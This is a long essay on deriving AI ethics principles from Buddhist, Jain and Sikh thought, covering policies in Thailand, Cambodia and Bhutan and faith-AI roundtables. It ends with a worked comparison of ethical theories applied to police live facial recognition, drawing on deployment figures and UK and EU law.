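Buddhist compassion also covers animals, which few AI principles mention. Cameras in a chicken shed can find lame birds early, but they may also allow the farmer to keep more birds in the same space. An impact assessment should report both effects. Mill's utilitarian standard would require this too, but the Buddhist precept against killing goes further because it applies even to painless slaughter.

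The Buddha told lay followers not to trade in weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants or poisons. An AI company that kept to this list would refuse to sell software to arms manufacturers and slaughterhouses. Many Buddhists are less strict. Theravada monks may eat meat unless they have seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them, and Thailand, a mostly Buddhist country, is a major exporter of chicken.

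Machines might one day belong among the beings to protect. In a dialogue with scientists in 1987, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could take a computer as its physical basis. Buddhists have no agreed test for whether this has happened, so drafters of AI principles can do little more than require a review if good evidence of machine suffering appears.

The designer's motive matters because, according to a contribution to the Internet Governance Forum, the quality of the mind determines the nature of the action. Buddhists trace harmful motives to greed, hatred and delusion. Before building its flagging program, the benefits office could ask whether it wants to save money at claimants' expense, whether its officials resent claimants, and whether anyone has avoided checking the program's estimates. The question about delusion is especially useful because it makes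 careless ignorance a fault even when nobody meant harm.

A company can state motives it does not have, so a reviewer should compare the stated motives with the metrics that determine managers' bonuses and with what the team did after learning that the system had hurt someone.

### Non-self and the right to privacy

The IEEE committee concluded that, for Buddhists, privacy protects values that a well-functioning society needs, rather than independent selves, which ultimately do not exist. A critic can object that this leaves individuals defenceless, since a government could decide that society functions perfectly well without privacy. The danger has a precedent in the 1930s and 1940s, when some Japanese Zen teachers told soldiers that selflessness meant giving their lives for the emperor.

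Buddhist philosophers reply by distinguishing conventional from ultimate truth. Conventionally, persons exist, just as chariots do, and a claimant can lose her home because her landlord has seen her file. Ultimately, neither persons nor states exist independently of their parts and causes, so an official can't use the doctrine of non-self to put the state's interests above the claimant's.

The precepts also support privacy without relying on any theory of the self. An office that copies claimants' messages without asking breaks the precept against taking what is not given. Keown has argued that such duties imply rights, so if others must not take a claimant's messages, she has a claim against anyone who does. Some Buddhists dislike the language of rights because they think insisting on one's rights strengthens attachment to the self.

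The reply works less well in the case of a kind official who secretly reads messages to find claimants at risk of suicide. The official acts without greed or hatred and may well reduce suffering. A Buddhist can still recommend a firm rule, since very few officials are wise enough to be sure of their own motives. The drafter should write that rule as an enforceable right, because a claimant can challenge an official's access to her messages but can't inspect the official's mind.

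### What Buddhist-majority countries have published

About nine in ten Thais are Buddhists, but their government's AI principles contain very little Buddhism. The *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline* (2020), from the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, has six principles: competitiveness and sustainable development; law, ethics and international standards; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; and reliability. The ministry bases them on law, ethics, human rights and the country's 20-year national strategy.

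The Thai words for ethics (*chariyatham*), virtue (*khunnatham*) and fair (*pen tham*) all contain *tham*, the Thai form of *dharma*, but they are everyday words. The ministry also uses the Buddhist calendar, as Thai officials normally do, so it dates the AlphaGo program's victory over the world Go champion to 2560. Neither the words nor the calendar affects what a developer has to do.

Hongladarom wonders how economic competitiveness could be an ethical principle, and attributes its inclusion to the Thai bureaucracy's long preoccupation with development. The criticism is fair to the heading but less fair to the text under it, where the ministry begins with lasting benefit and well-being for people, society, the economy and the environment. In an earlier paper, *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, Hongladarom (2021) found an unresolved tension between joining the advanced economies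 and keeping traditional values.

Who wrote the draft helps explain the result. All four named authors came from Mahidol University's engineering faculty, and the Bangkok Post's *First draft for AI ethics framed* reports that Microsoft Thailand also worked on it. Thai officials also looked abroad when they later drafted binding rules. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, they modelled a draft decree on the EU's AI Act, then put new draft principles out for public comment in June 2025.

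Local values may still enter through vague wording. *Non-western AI ethics guidelines*, by Hongladarom and Jerd Bandasak (2023), observes that many such documents require developers to "be ethical" without saying what that involves. A Thai engineer might use Buddhist ideas to interpret this requirement, but a Muslim colleague would interpret it differently.

Cambodia's constitution makes Buddhism the state religion. The Buddhist work on AI there comes from a university, CamTech (2025), which recommends interdependence, non-self and ethical awareness as starting points. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, finds that Buddhists everywhere have mostly been customers of AI and have done far less to shape it.

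Bhutan's official policy has the clearest link to Buddhism, through Gross National Happiness. Business Bhutan's *Bhutan Charts Bold Course to Harness AI* reports that the national AI strategy of 2025 serves this vision and the country's "ethical and cultural values", but lists its principles as digital sovereignty, equity and environmental responsibility. The praise for Bhutan's perspective on mindfulness at a workshop on AI policy came from a Canadian diplomat, according to The Star's *Bhutan, Canada partner to strengthen AI policy and governance* (2026).

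Gross National Happiness could support a more specific principle, because Bhutan measures it. Researchers survey people on nine areas of life, including health, use of time and psychological well-being, and ask about prayer and meditation. They count people as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators. If *h* is the share of people who are not yet happy, and *a* is the average share of indicators in which those people lack enough, the index is

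$$GNH = 1 - h \times a$$

With *h* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.4, the index is 0.80. An AI system that reduces *a* to 0.36 raises the index to 0.82. A system that only makes happy people richer leaves the index unchanged, although a utilitarian would count their gains. Someone drafting AI principles in Bhutan could therefore require public AI projects to show which shortages they reduce, and for whom.

DHI InnoTech, the technology arm of Bhutan's state-owned investment company, plans to build a national language model "grounded in Bhutanese values" (*Bhutan LLM*). In the early 1990s, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, most of them Hindus, fled Bhutan or were forced out after the government imposed the majority's language and dress. The model's developers should therefore specify whose values they mean and let the remaining Nepali-speaking citizens help choose them.

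## Deriving principles from Jain and Sikh ethics

Jains, like Buddhists, extend moral concern beyond human beings, but they count far more things as alive. Mahavira, who taught in northern India around the same time as the Buddha, held that plants, water and soil also have souls. Sikh ethics is about two thousand years younger and focuses on human equality. It requires people to fight injustice as well as avoid causing it.

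### Non-harm and non-possession

*Ahimsa* (non-harm) applies to thoughts and words as well as deeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), Jains also hold people responsible for harm they delegate and harm they allow. If the benefits office's flagging program wrongs claimants, the firm that wrote it, the office that bought it and an auditor who noticed and kept quiet all share the blame. From this, a drafter can derive a requirement that no contract may shift all responsibility for harm to someone else.

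Sanghrajka (2026), in *Understanding Nonviolence through the eyes of the religion of its origin*, explains that harm from haste or inattention also matters morally, even when nobody intended it.

Jains grade living beings by their senses. Plants and the tiny beings in earth and water have only touch. Worms also have taste, ants add smell, bees add sight, and humans and other mammals have all five. Sanghrajka writes that harm is morally the same whatever the victim's species or intelligence, but the rules for laypeople are more lenient about harming beings with fewer senses. *Jaina Philosophy and Religion* explains that a householder can't vow to spare immobile beings, such as plants. The grading therefore gives a designer a rough order of priority, but no numerical weights for comparing harms to different beings.

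A drafter can turn ahimsa into a rule of least harm. If *N* is the set of designs that meet a stated need, and *H*(*a*) is the harm that design *a* does to all living beings, the designer chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in N}H(a)$$

Suppose a vegetable grower needs to save 90 percent of a crop from insects. A drone that finds and sprays the insects saves 95 percent, and a program that predicts when to put up nets saves 92 percent. Under the rule, the grower should choose the nets, because the extra 3 percent does not justify killing the insects. A utilitarian would weigh the extra vegetables against the insects' suffering. The Jain answer depends on how the grower defines the need, so the drafter should require a written definition before anyone compares designs. Under the same rule, developers should use the smallest language model that can do a job, since data centers use water and electricity.

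*Aparigraha* (non-possession) means owning little and not clinging to it. Monks and nuns give up property, while laypeople limit what they own. Pragya (2024), in *Caring for the Earth and Empowering the Poor*, recommends it as a basis for sustainable living, and a drafter can extend it to data. Suppose the flagging program uses 40 facts about each claimant. Removing 28 of them does not change its errors, but removing any more adds wrong flags. The office must then delete the 28 under non-possession, but may keep the other 12 under the principle of non-harm. European law also requires organisations to minimise personal data, but to protect the person described. For a Jain, hoarding also harms the hoarder, so a claimant's consent would not excuse it.

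### Seven answers to "Is this model fair?"

When a disciple could not say whether the world is eternal, Mahavira answered that it both is and isn't, because it never stops existing but constantly changes. Jain philosophers developed such answers into *anekantavada*, the doctrine of many-sidedness, and *syadvada*, a method of qualifying statements with the word *syat*, "in some respect". The three basic answers are yes, no and "inexpressible", which can be used alone or together in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways.

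Suppose the benefits office says that its flagging program is fair, and an auditor compares two districts.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid claims | 200 | 100 |
| Right flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 10% | 4.4% |

The seven statements then come out as follows.

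| Qualified statement | What it means here |
|---|---|
| In some respect, the program is fair | For an investigator, a flag is equally reliable in both districts |
| In some respect, it is not fair | A claimant who made no mistake is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the north |
| In some respect, it is fair and not fair | Both findings hold, stated one after the other |
| In some respect, its fairness is inexpressible | No single verdict expresses both findings at once |
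| It is fair and inexpressible | Flags are equally reliable, but there is no single verdict |
| It is not fair and inexpressible | Blameless northerners face more risk, and there is no single verdict |
| It is fair, not fair and inexpressible | Both findings hold, and there is no single verdict |

The last three add little to an audit, but with the first four, the office has to say what it means by "fair". The philosopher Samantabhadra taught that a thing exists with respect to its own substance, place, time and state. An auditor can adapt this list by naming the version of the program, the office using it, the period tested and the threshold for a flag.

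Better wording won't remove the conflict between the first two statements. Let *b* be the share of claims that are overpaid, *d* the share of those that the program catches, and *q* the share of flags that are right. The share of correct claims it wrongly flags is

$$w=d\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here *d* and *q* are both 0.6 in each district, but *b* is 0.2 in the north and 0.1 in the south, so *w* is 10 percent in the north and 4.4 percent in the south. As long as *b* differs between the districts and some of the program's flags are wrong, the program cannot equalise *d*, *q* and *w* at once. Mathematicians call this an impossibility result, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that anekantavada describes impossibility results "as well as anything".

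A company could abuse the method by publishing only the standpoint from which its product looks good. Jain philosophers thought their rivals typically made the error of relying on one standpoint. In their view, Buddhists saw change but missed permanence, while followers of Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school, saw unity but missed difference. A drafter should therefore require companies to report results from the standpoints of both the people who use the decisions and the people who suffer the errors, and to define those standpoints before testing starts.

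Many-sidedness still allows some opinions to be better than others. Each qualified statement about the program is true or false, and the auditor's figures show which. Soni (1998), in *Manifoldness, Jaina theory of*, notes that Jains defended their own doctrine as vehemently as other schools defended theirs. The method can't determine which gap the office should close first. Ahimsa helps somewhat, because it directs attention to the 120 people whose correct claims the program flagged.

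### Whether non-harm permits any deployment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even breathing or walking can do harm, so strict non-harm permits a Jain monk or nun almost no action. Many monks and nuns refuse to use electric lights or microphones. Sanghrajka puts their number at about 15,000, all in India, and describes their discipline as an ideal against which laypeople measure themselves.

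Jain laypeople follow a rule they can combine with a job and a family. Jain writers divide harm into four kinds, and *Aspects of Jaina Religion* explains that a householder must abstain from the first and reduce the other three as far as possible.

| Kind of harm | Example with AI | Layperson's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | An app designed to humiliate people | Never do it |
| Household | The power and water used by a family's chatbot | Reduce it |
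| Occupational | Mistakes by a carefully tested medical program | Reduce it |
| Defensive | Software that brings down an attacker's drones | Reduce it |

*Jaina Ethics* calls war in self-defence a "necessary evil", so a lay Jain could work on software for defensive drones but not on a weapon for conquest. According to *Lessons of Ahimsa and Anekanta for Contemporary Life*, certain texts forbid animal husbandry and trade in alcohol, and people in permitted occupations must still be honest and extremely careful. On that view, a Jain software firm should not supply a poultry farm, even with a program that makes the birds healthier.

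The flagging program is a harder case. Officials don't intend the 850 wrong flags in the middle group of claims, but they know roughly how many to expect, and some are avoidable. Sanghrajka's criteria include whether someone could have prevented the harm. If having a clerk check each flag before the office stops payment would catch 600 of the 850, the office can't excuse those 600 as occupational harm. It may be able to excuse the other 250, but Sanghrajka insists that unavoidable harm is never morally neutral. At the end of an annual festival, Jains ask forgiveness of everyone they may have hurt. An office could adopt a version of this by publishing its errors each year and apologising to the people affected.

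A utilitarian stops adding checks when their burden outweighs the harm they prevent. The Jain duty to keep reducing harm has no such stopping point, so the drafter has to supply one, such as a yearly review of whether a less harmful method has become available.

### Equality, service and resistance

Sikh scripture opens with *ik onkar*, which means that God is one. Sikhs conclude from this that the same divine light is in everyone, and their scripture tells people to recognise that light and not ask about caste. Sikhs practise this equality in the *langar*, the free kitchen at every gurdwara (Sikh place of worship), where visitors of any religion or class sit together and eat the same food. They have not always upheld this equality, and some gurdwaras still serve mainly one caste.

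The langar depends on *seva*, selfless service, and *vand chhakna*, sharing what one has earned. Many Sikhs give a tenth of their income. The main obstacle to both is *haumai*, the self-centredness that makes people think of themselves as separate from God and one another. Someone who serves meals to win praise is still acting from haumai. The daily prayer ends by asking for *sarbat da bhala*, the welfare of all.

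Sikhs also have a duty to resist injustice. In 1675 the Mughal authorities executed Guru Tegh Bahadur. According to Sikh tradition, he died defending the right of Kashmiri Hindus to keep their religion. His son Guru Gobind Singh taught that people may take up the sword when all other means have failed. But he praised a Sikh named Kanhaiya for giving water to wounded enemy soldiers.

Devinder Pal Singh, who writes for the Sikh website SikhNet, applies several of these ideas to AI. He asks Sikhs to oppose biased predictive policing, help people who lose jobs to automation, and include marginalised communities in decisions. Most secular lists of principles contain similar advice, but the practices of the langar and the history of resistance support more specific requirements.

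**Discrimination.** Suppose the benefits office uses face recognition to check identities, and the program wrongly rejects 2 percent of bareheaded claimants and 9 percent of those wearing turbans. Telling Sikhs to uncover their heads might equalise the error rates, but it would make them give up a religious duty when nobody else has to. The office should improve the program or offer another way to prove identity. Following Tegh Bahadur's example, it should do the same for Muslim women in headscarves and anyone else in the same position.

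At a langar, anyone can eat for free, and nobody has to show that they deserve a meal. An essential public service that uses AI should likewise be free, and open to people without a smartphone or an email address.

**Shared benefit.** If automation saves the office £500,000 a year, vand chhakna requires the office to share some of that money with the clerks it no longer needs. The traditional share of one tenth would be £50,000, but that proportion was meant for personal income and may be too low here.

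**Ego.** Developers should let outsiders judge their work, since pride makes people poor judges of themselves. Their chatbot should not flatter users, because flattery feeds haumai, the Sikh term for ego.

Confucian remonstrance obliges a clerk to tell a superior that the program is wrong. A Sikh clerk whose superior ignores the warning must go further and resist by refusing to operate the program or reporting it to a regulator. The drafter should protect clerks who do this, including when the victims are strangers.

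### The welfare of all and the greatest total

Sarbat da bhala ("the welfare of all") can conflict with utilitarianism, despite sounding similar, because maximizing total welfare can leave some people out. Suppose a benefits app would give 95,000 claimants 3 units of well-being each and do nothing for 5,000 who can't use it, while a slower service with telephone lines and counters would give all 100,000 claimants 2.5 units each. A utilitarian would choose the app because it produces 285,000 units in total, compared with 250,000 for the slower service. A Sikh drafter has reason to choose the slower service because it helps every claimant.

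The prayer gives no rule for how much the majority should lose to include everyone, and insisting on the slower service would be hard to defend if it gave each person only 0.1 units. "The welfare of all" also can't mean that nobody may ever lose, since resisting an oppressor makes the oppressor worse off. The most workable reading is that nobody may be left out of an essential service, and that officials should look for a way to include the excluded before they accept a lower total. In this example, they could launch the app and keep the counters open for the 5,000.

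### How the two traditions reach governments and developers

No country has a Jain or Sikh majority, and no national government appears to have based its AI principles on either tradition. Indian officials use the phrase "do no harm" about AI, but it is also an old maxim of Western medicine. The closest thing to official support came at a celebration of Mahavira's birth that a Jain organisation held with the Indian embassy in Washington. New India Abroad's *Experts link Mahavir philosophy to ethical AI governance today* quotes the embassy's deputy chief of mission, Namgya Khampa, as saying that India's heritage guides its policies daily, but does not connect her remark to any AI rule.

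There is little scholarship on AI and Jain or Sikh ethics. *Insistent Life*, by Donaldson and Bajželj, is a full-length study of Jain medical ethics, but there seems to be no comparable book on AI in either tradition. *ArGen* (2025) includes ahimsa among its principles for a language model, but warns that translating ideas into principles in this way oversimplifies them. Other writers are more interested in using AI to serve the religion. Religion Unplugged's *‘Another Step In The Evolution’* describes JainGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about Jain scripture, and Singh (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sikhism*, discusses translating Sikh scripture and the danger of mistranslating it. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that even in research on AI bias, only 0.2 percent of more than 12,000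 papers, or about 24, covered religion.

Developers are more likely to meet these ideas in person. On 30 April 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. The Sikh Coalition, an American civil rights group, took part, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and a partner in the project, wants it to produce "norms or principles" that companies will follow. Further meetings are planned in other countries.

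The longer guest list in IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* includes Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim, Jewish and Christian groups, but no Jain organisation. Participants could not attribute remarks to one another outside the room, so nobody can trace a later product change to what the Sikh delegates said.

Anthropic has also consulted more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which does not name them. The document states that the company does not want to align its models with any one tradition. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* lists Sikhism among the traditions represented at a late April meeting, which may have been the New York roundtable. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist who attended an earlier session with Anthropic, recalled people asking what to do with the information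 they now had.

Religious groups can speak at these meetings but have no power to decide anything. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that the meetings were at best "a distraction". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that participants assume companies will build these systems and discuss only how to make the result good. A Jain delegate could have raised the same objection, since the rule of least harm requires first asking whether anyone needs the system.

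## One system judged by every theory

Live facial recognition checks the faces of people passing a camera against a police watchlist while they are still nearby. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for everyone on the list, and alerts an officer when two sets are similar enough. The officer looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Nearly everyone who walks past is of no interest to the police, so anyone applying one of the theories has to weigh the benefit of finding a few people against what the search does to the rest.

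### The case and the published figures

Suppose police put cameras in a city square and scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 20 are wanted. The system catches 90 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. These figures are illustrative. They give 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 15 percent of alerts are right:

$$\frac{0.9\times 20}{0.9\times 20+0.0001\times 999{,}980}\approx\frac{18}{118}\approx 0.15$$

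The system rarely misidentifies a face, but the square contains about 50,000 other people for every wanted person, so false alerts outnumber correct ones.

Police forces have published better results. The London street figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the Australian ones from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The railway figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

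| Deployment | Faces scanned | Result | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 1,000,000 | 18 correct alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3,000,000 | 962 arrests | 10 | About 3 |
| Western Australia Police, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 arrests | 9 | 6.5 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | No arrests | 1 | About 2 |

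The Australian system produced 292 alerts in all, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026), so about 97 percent of them were right. It produced false alerts at one-fifteenth the rate in the illustrative case, and far more people on the watchlist walked past it. The watchlist included some people who were not wanted for arrest. Alerts also led officers to speak to 146 registered sex offenders and to find 10 people for welfare checks.

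Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but they will then miss more wanted people. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) says it requires a similarity score of at least 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. Police can't measure how many wanted people a system misses in street deployments, because nobody knows who walked past unnoticed.

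### The utilitarian sum

Suppose a correct alert is worth 1,000 units of well-being, a false alert costs 50, and each scan costs *c* units of privacy. The total is

$$W=18\times 1{,}000-100\times 50-1{,}000{,}000\,c=13{,}000-1{,}000{,}000\,c$$

A utilitarian approves if *c* is 0.01, because the total is +3,000, but objects if *c* is 0.02, because the total is −7,000. The total is zero when *c* is 0.013.

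Nobody has measured *c*. The Met says around 80 percent of Londoners support its use of the technology, but that figure doesn't show how much the others lose. At the break-even point, one wrongful stop does as much harm as about 3,800 scans. The average loss also reaches 0.013 if one person in every 1,000 loses 13 units, about a quarter of the harm of a wrongful stop, and the rest lose nothing. Someone who stays away from a protest because of the cameras could easily lose that much.

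The result depends much more on how many wanted people the system finds than on how accurate it is. If false alerts in the square fell to London's rate of about 3 per million, the break-even privacy harm would rise only from 0.013 to 0.018 units per scan. If each arrest is worth 1,000 units, the Met's year breaks even at about 0.32 units per scan and the Australian trial at 0.088. The railway trial fails at any privacy harm above zero, even before a utilitarian counts the £320,000 that Liang reports it cost.

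The first two break-even figures are probably too high, because police would have caught some of these people anyway. A utilitarian should count only the harm prevented by the additional arrests. An alert is also worth less when the person is not wanted. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* points out that most people whom the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

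Utilitarians can disagree even if they accept all the police figures. Hedonists and preference utilitarians will set different values for *c*, because they disagree about whether unnoticed scans cause harm. A rule utilitarian looks beyond a single deployment. The Met planned to mount cameras on structures such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Someone who works there could pass them 500 times a year and, at 0.013 per scan, would lose 6.5 units.

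### People the police have no reason to suspect

A deontologist first asks what police may do to the 999,980 people they are not looking for. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, says the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects". Civil Liberties Australia objects that police in Western Australia scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever".

Kant's formula of humanity supports these objections less directly than it seems to. The police use people as a means only if they gain something from those people's involvement. A passer-by who is not on the watchlist does not help them find those who are, and the search would be easier if that person had stayed at home. The charge is stronger when the police also want to deter crime, which the legal scholar Page (2026) notes is one of the Met's stated aims in *The legality of police live facial recognition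 policy*. Cameras deter offenders by watching everyone, so the police then do gain something from the passer-by's involvement.

The objection about suspicion doesn't depend on this argument. If an officer demanded identity papers from everyone in the square, most people would think the officer needed a reason for each demand. Deleting the data immediately would limit later misuse, but it wouldn't give the officer a reason. Defenders of the cameras can reply that an officer is allowed to stand in the square with 20 photographs and look at every face. The two sides disagree about whether a machine that takes biometric measurements from a million people is doing the same thing faster or something different. A deontologist who values anonymity in public will say it is different, because no officer could remember a watchlist of thousands or check every face against it.

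Consent does little to justify the scans. The Met puts up signs, but people have a choice only if they can easily take another route, and commuters in a station usually can't. Page reports that Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, avoids protests and public events where police use the system. She can refuse the scan only by missing events she has a right to attend.

False alerts also raise the question of what the police owe the person they stop. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes an error near London Bridge in February 2024. The system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He says the stop left him distressed and afraid of another mistake,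 which is a reasonable fear for someone who looks like a person on the list. A utilitarian can count his distress among the system's harms, but a deontologist will say that the police owed him an explanation and should not have made him prove who he was.

The Met's more recent false alerts had milder consequences. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in its 2024–25 figures, and they spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

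Deontologists can still disagree about whether to ban the technology. The state has a duty to protect people from violence, and over a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls. One may therefore accept a search for a few dangerous people when no milder method would find them, while another will say that the duty to protect victims does not permit the police to search everyone else.

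### Trustworthy officials and particular duties

Confucians look first at the people operating the cameras. In the *Analects* (12.7), Confucius says that a government needs food, weapons and the people's trust, and that trust is the last it should give up. The Met reports that 74 percent of Londoners trust it and credits facial recognition with helping to build that trust. A citywide survey can't isolate the cameras' effect on trust, and it reveals little about people stopped by mistake. A Confucian would want the police to interview those people and publish their answers.

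Fung and Etienne contrast Chinese trust in the state with European fear of surveillance, and cite French reluctance to install the government's Covid-tracking app. According to the Met's survey figures, however, most Londoners accept a form of surveillance that one would expect them to resist, given this contrast.

*Analects* 2.3 warns that people ruled by punishments learn to evade them without shame, which applies closely to signposted cameras. A wanted person can read the sign and take another street. The Met reported a 10.5 percent fall in crime in Croydon, where it tested fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The figure compares crime there with the previous year, so it doesn't show whether the cameras caused the fall or whether some offenders moved elsewhere. Even if the cameras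 caused it, a Confucian would not think people had become better. Thompson volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence, which is closer to what Confucius recommended.

A Confucian who follows Fung and Etienne may accept the cameras as a form of care from a responsible elder. One who stresses remonstrance, or telling rulers when they are wrong, will want the cameras kept away from lawful protests, where citizens do this. Xunzi gave punishment a larger role than Confucius did, so his followers could approve of the arrests while still demanding upright officers.

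Under Hindu role duty, a police officer's *dharma* includes finding wanted people. The *Manusmriti* tells the king to use spies as his eyes and praises punishment for protecting people while they sleep, which goes further than many modern readers would like. But it also warns that punishment without due consideration destroys everything, and an officer who treats an alert as proof has not given the case that consideration.

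Role duty is most useful for deciding what should follow a correct alert, because officers owe different things to different people on the list.

| Person on the watchlist | What the officer owes this person | What the officer must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wanted for robbery | A lawful arrest and the reason for it | Search the person's companions merely for being there |
| A registered offender under court conditions | A check of those conditions | Announce the person's record to bystanders |
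| A missing adult who left a violent home | A check that the person is safe | Tell the family where the person is |

Everyone else in the square owes the officer nothing and has no role in the search, so the officer should learn nothing about them. Neither officers nor the supplier should earn more when arrests rise, because the Gita teaches people to act without attachment to reward. Hindus could disagree about the scan itself. Those who start from the ruler's duty to protect will accept it, while those who start from the duty of non-harm that everyone shares will first ask whether officers could manage without it.

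### Suffering, least harm and unequal errors

In *What Buddhism Can Do for AI Ethics*, a magazine article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, Hongladarom requires proof that facial recognition reduces suffering or promotes well-being. The benefit must reach everyone, not only those who use the technology. Using it to repress people is clearly wrong. Where the effects are unclear, those who want to use it must prove that it does no harm.

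This burden of proof settles the case the utilitarian sum left open. A utilitarian who doesn't know whether *c* is 0.01 or 0.02 has to guess, but Hongladarom's rule requires the police to wait until they know. The railway trial clearly fails the test. By June 2026 it had scanned over 330,000 faces without producing a correct alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The Croydon figures are more promising, but to meet the burden the Met would have to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

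Buddhists also count the suffering of the person arrested. In one early story, the Buddha reforms the murderer Angulimala, and the king who has come to capture him leaves him alone. Some Buddhists would conclude that an arrest does good only if it leads to treatment or reform. Others would think it enough that the arrest protects the next victim, and would accept the cameras on weaker evidence.

To apply the Jain rule of least harm, suppose the police need to find the 20 wanted people and already know where 12 of them live. Visiting those 12 harms no bystanders. The cameras are then useful only for the other eight. They would catch about seven of them, while still scanning a million people and producing 100 false alerts. The benefit falls to 7,200 units, and the utilitarian break-even drops from 0.013 to 0.0022. A Jain would want the police to narrow the search further, perhaps by scanning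 only one station exit on a day when they expect a particular person.

Many-sidedness helps with the dispute over errors in Western Australia. Police divided the nine false alerts by all the faces scanned and reported an error rate of 0.00065 percent, a method Civil Liberties Australia disputes. Dividing by the 292 alerts instead gives 3.08 percent. Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that someone walking past will trigger a false alert, and the second is the chance that an alert an officer receives is false. In the illustrative case, the two rates are 0.01 percent and 85 percent, so an officer who knew only the first would trust the system far too much.

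A Jain monk could reject the whole operation, because an arrest may require force. Lay Jains, who are allowed to use force in defence, could accept the operation as a last resort.

The Sikh principle of equality becomes decisive if the errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the crowd but receives 50 of the 100 false alerts. Its members face 5 false alerts per 10,000 scans and everyone else about 0.56, a ninefold difference. The utilitarian total above stays the same, because it depends only on the number of false alerts.

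There is some evidence of such a pattern in London. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and the system treated everyone alike, the chance of eight or more of ten false alerts involving Black people would be about 5 percent. If a quarter were Black, it would be about 1 in 2,400. The make-up of the watchlist could also produce an imbalance, since people trigger false alerts by resembling someone on it.

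Testing the software can't remove inequality that comes from where police put the cameras. Page explains that the Met divides London into hexagons and treats the quarter with the most crime in each command area as hotspots. If a group makes up 10 percent of a city but 40 percent of the people in its hotspots, it will receive about 40 percent of the false alerts even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) reports the Green politician's warning that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities.

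Some Sikhs would refuse to operate the cameras until the police had corrected the imbalance. Others might point out that people in high-crime areas are also the most likely victims, and that *sarbat da bhala* includes their safety. They could keep the cameras and demand a closer match before officers stop anyone.

### The law in December 2026

**European Union.** The AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law permitting them. The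 operation in the square would be unlawful if its watchlist included shoplifters, but a search for one kidnapped child could be lawful.

Albayrakoglu and Aydin call the Act's bans on unacceptable practices its clearest duty-based element, because the bans apply whatever benefits those practices bring. The ban on live facial recognition fits that description poorly, because its exceptions depend on how much good the search might do. It resembles threshold deontology. A strict Kantian could still object to the exceptions, since the passers-by scanned during the search for the child have not consented. The ban also doesn't cover police who record the crowd and search the footage the next day, though they will have to follow the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

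**United Kingdom.** No statute deals specifically with live facial recognition. In April 2026 the High Court found the Met's policy lawful because it limits officers' discretion. Officers may use the system only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or where intelligence places a wanted person at a location. The policy requires a proportionality assessment for each use. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, so the court did not decide whether the benefits justify the scans. Page adds that the court did not consider whether the Met's use was necessary, and that Thompson intends to appeal.

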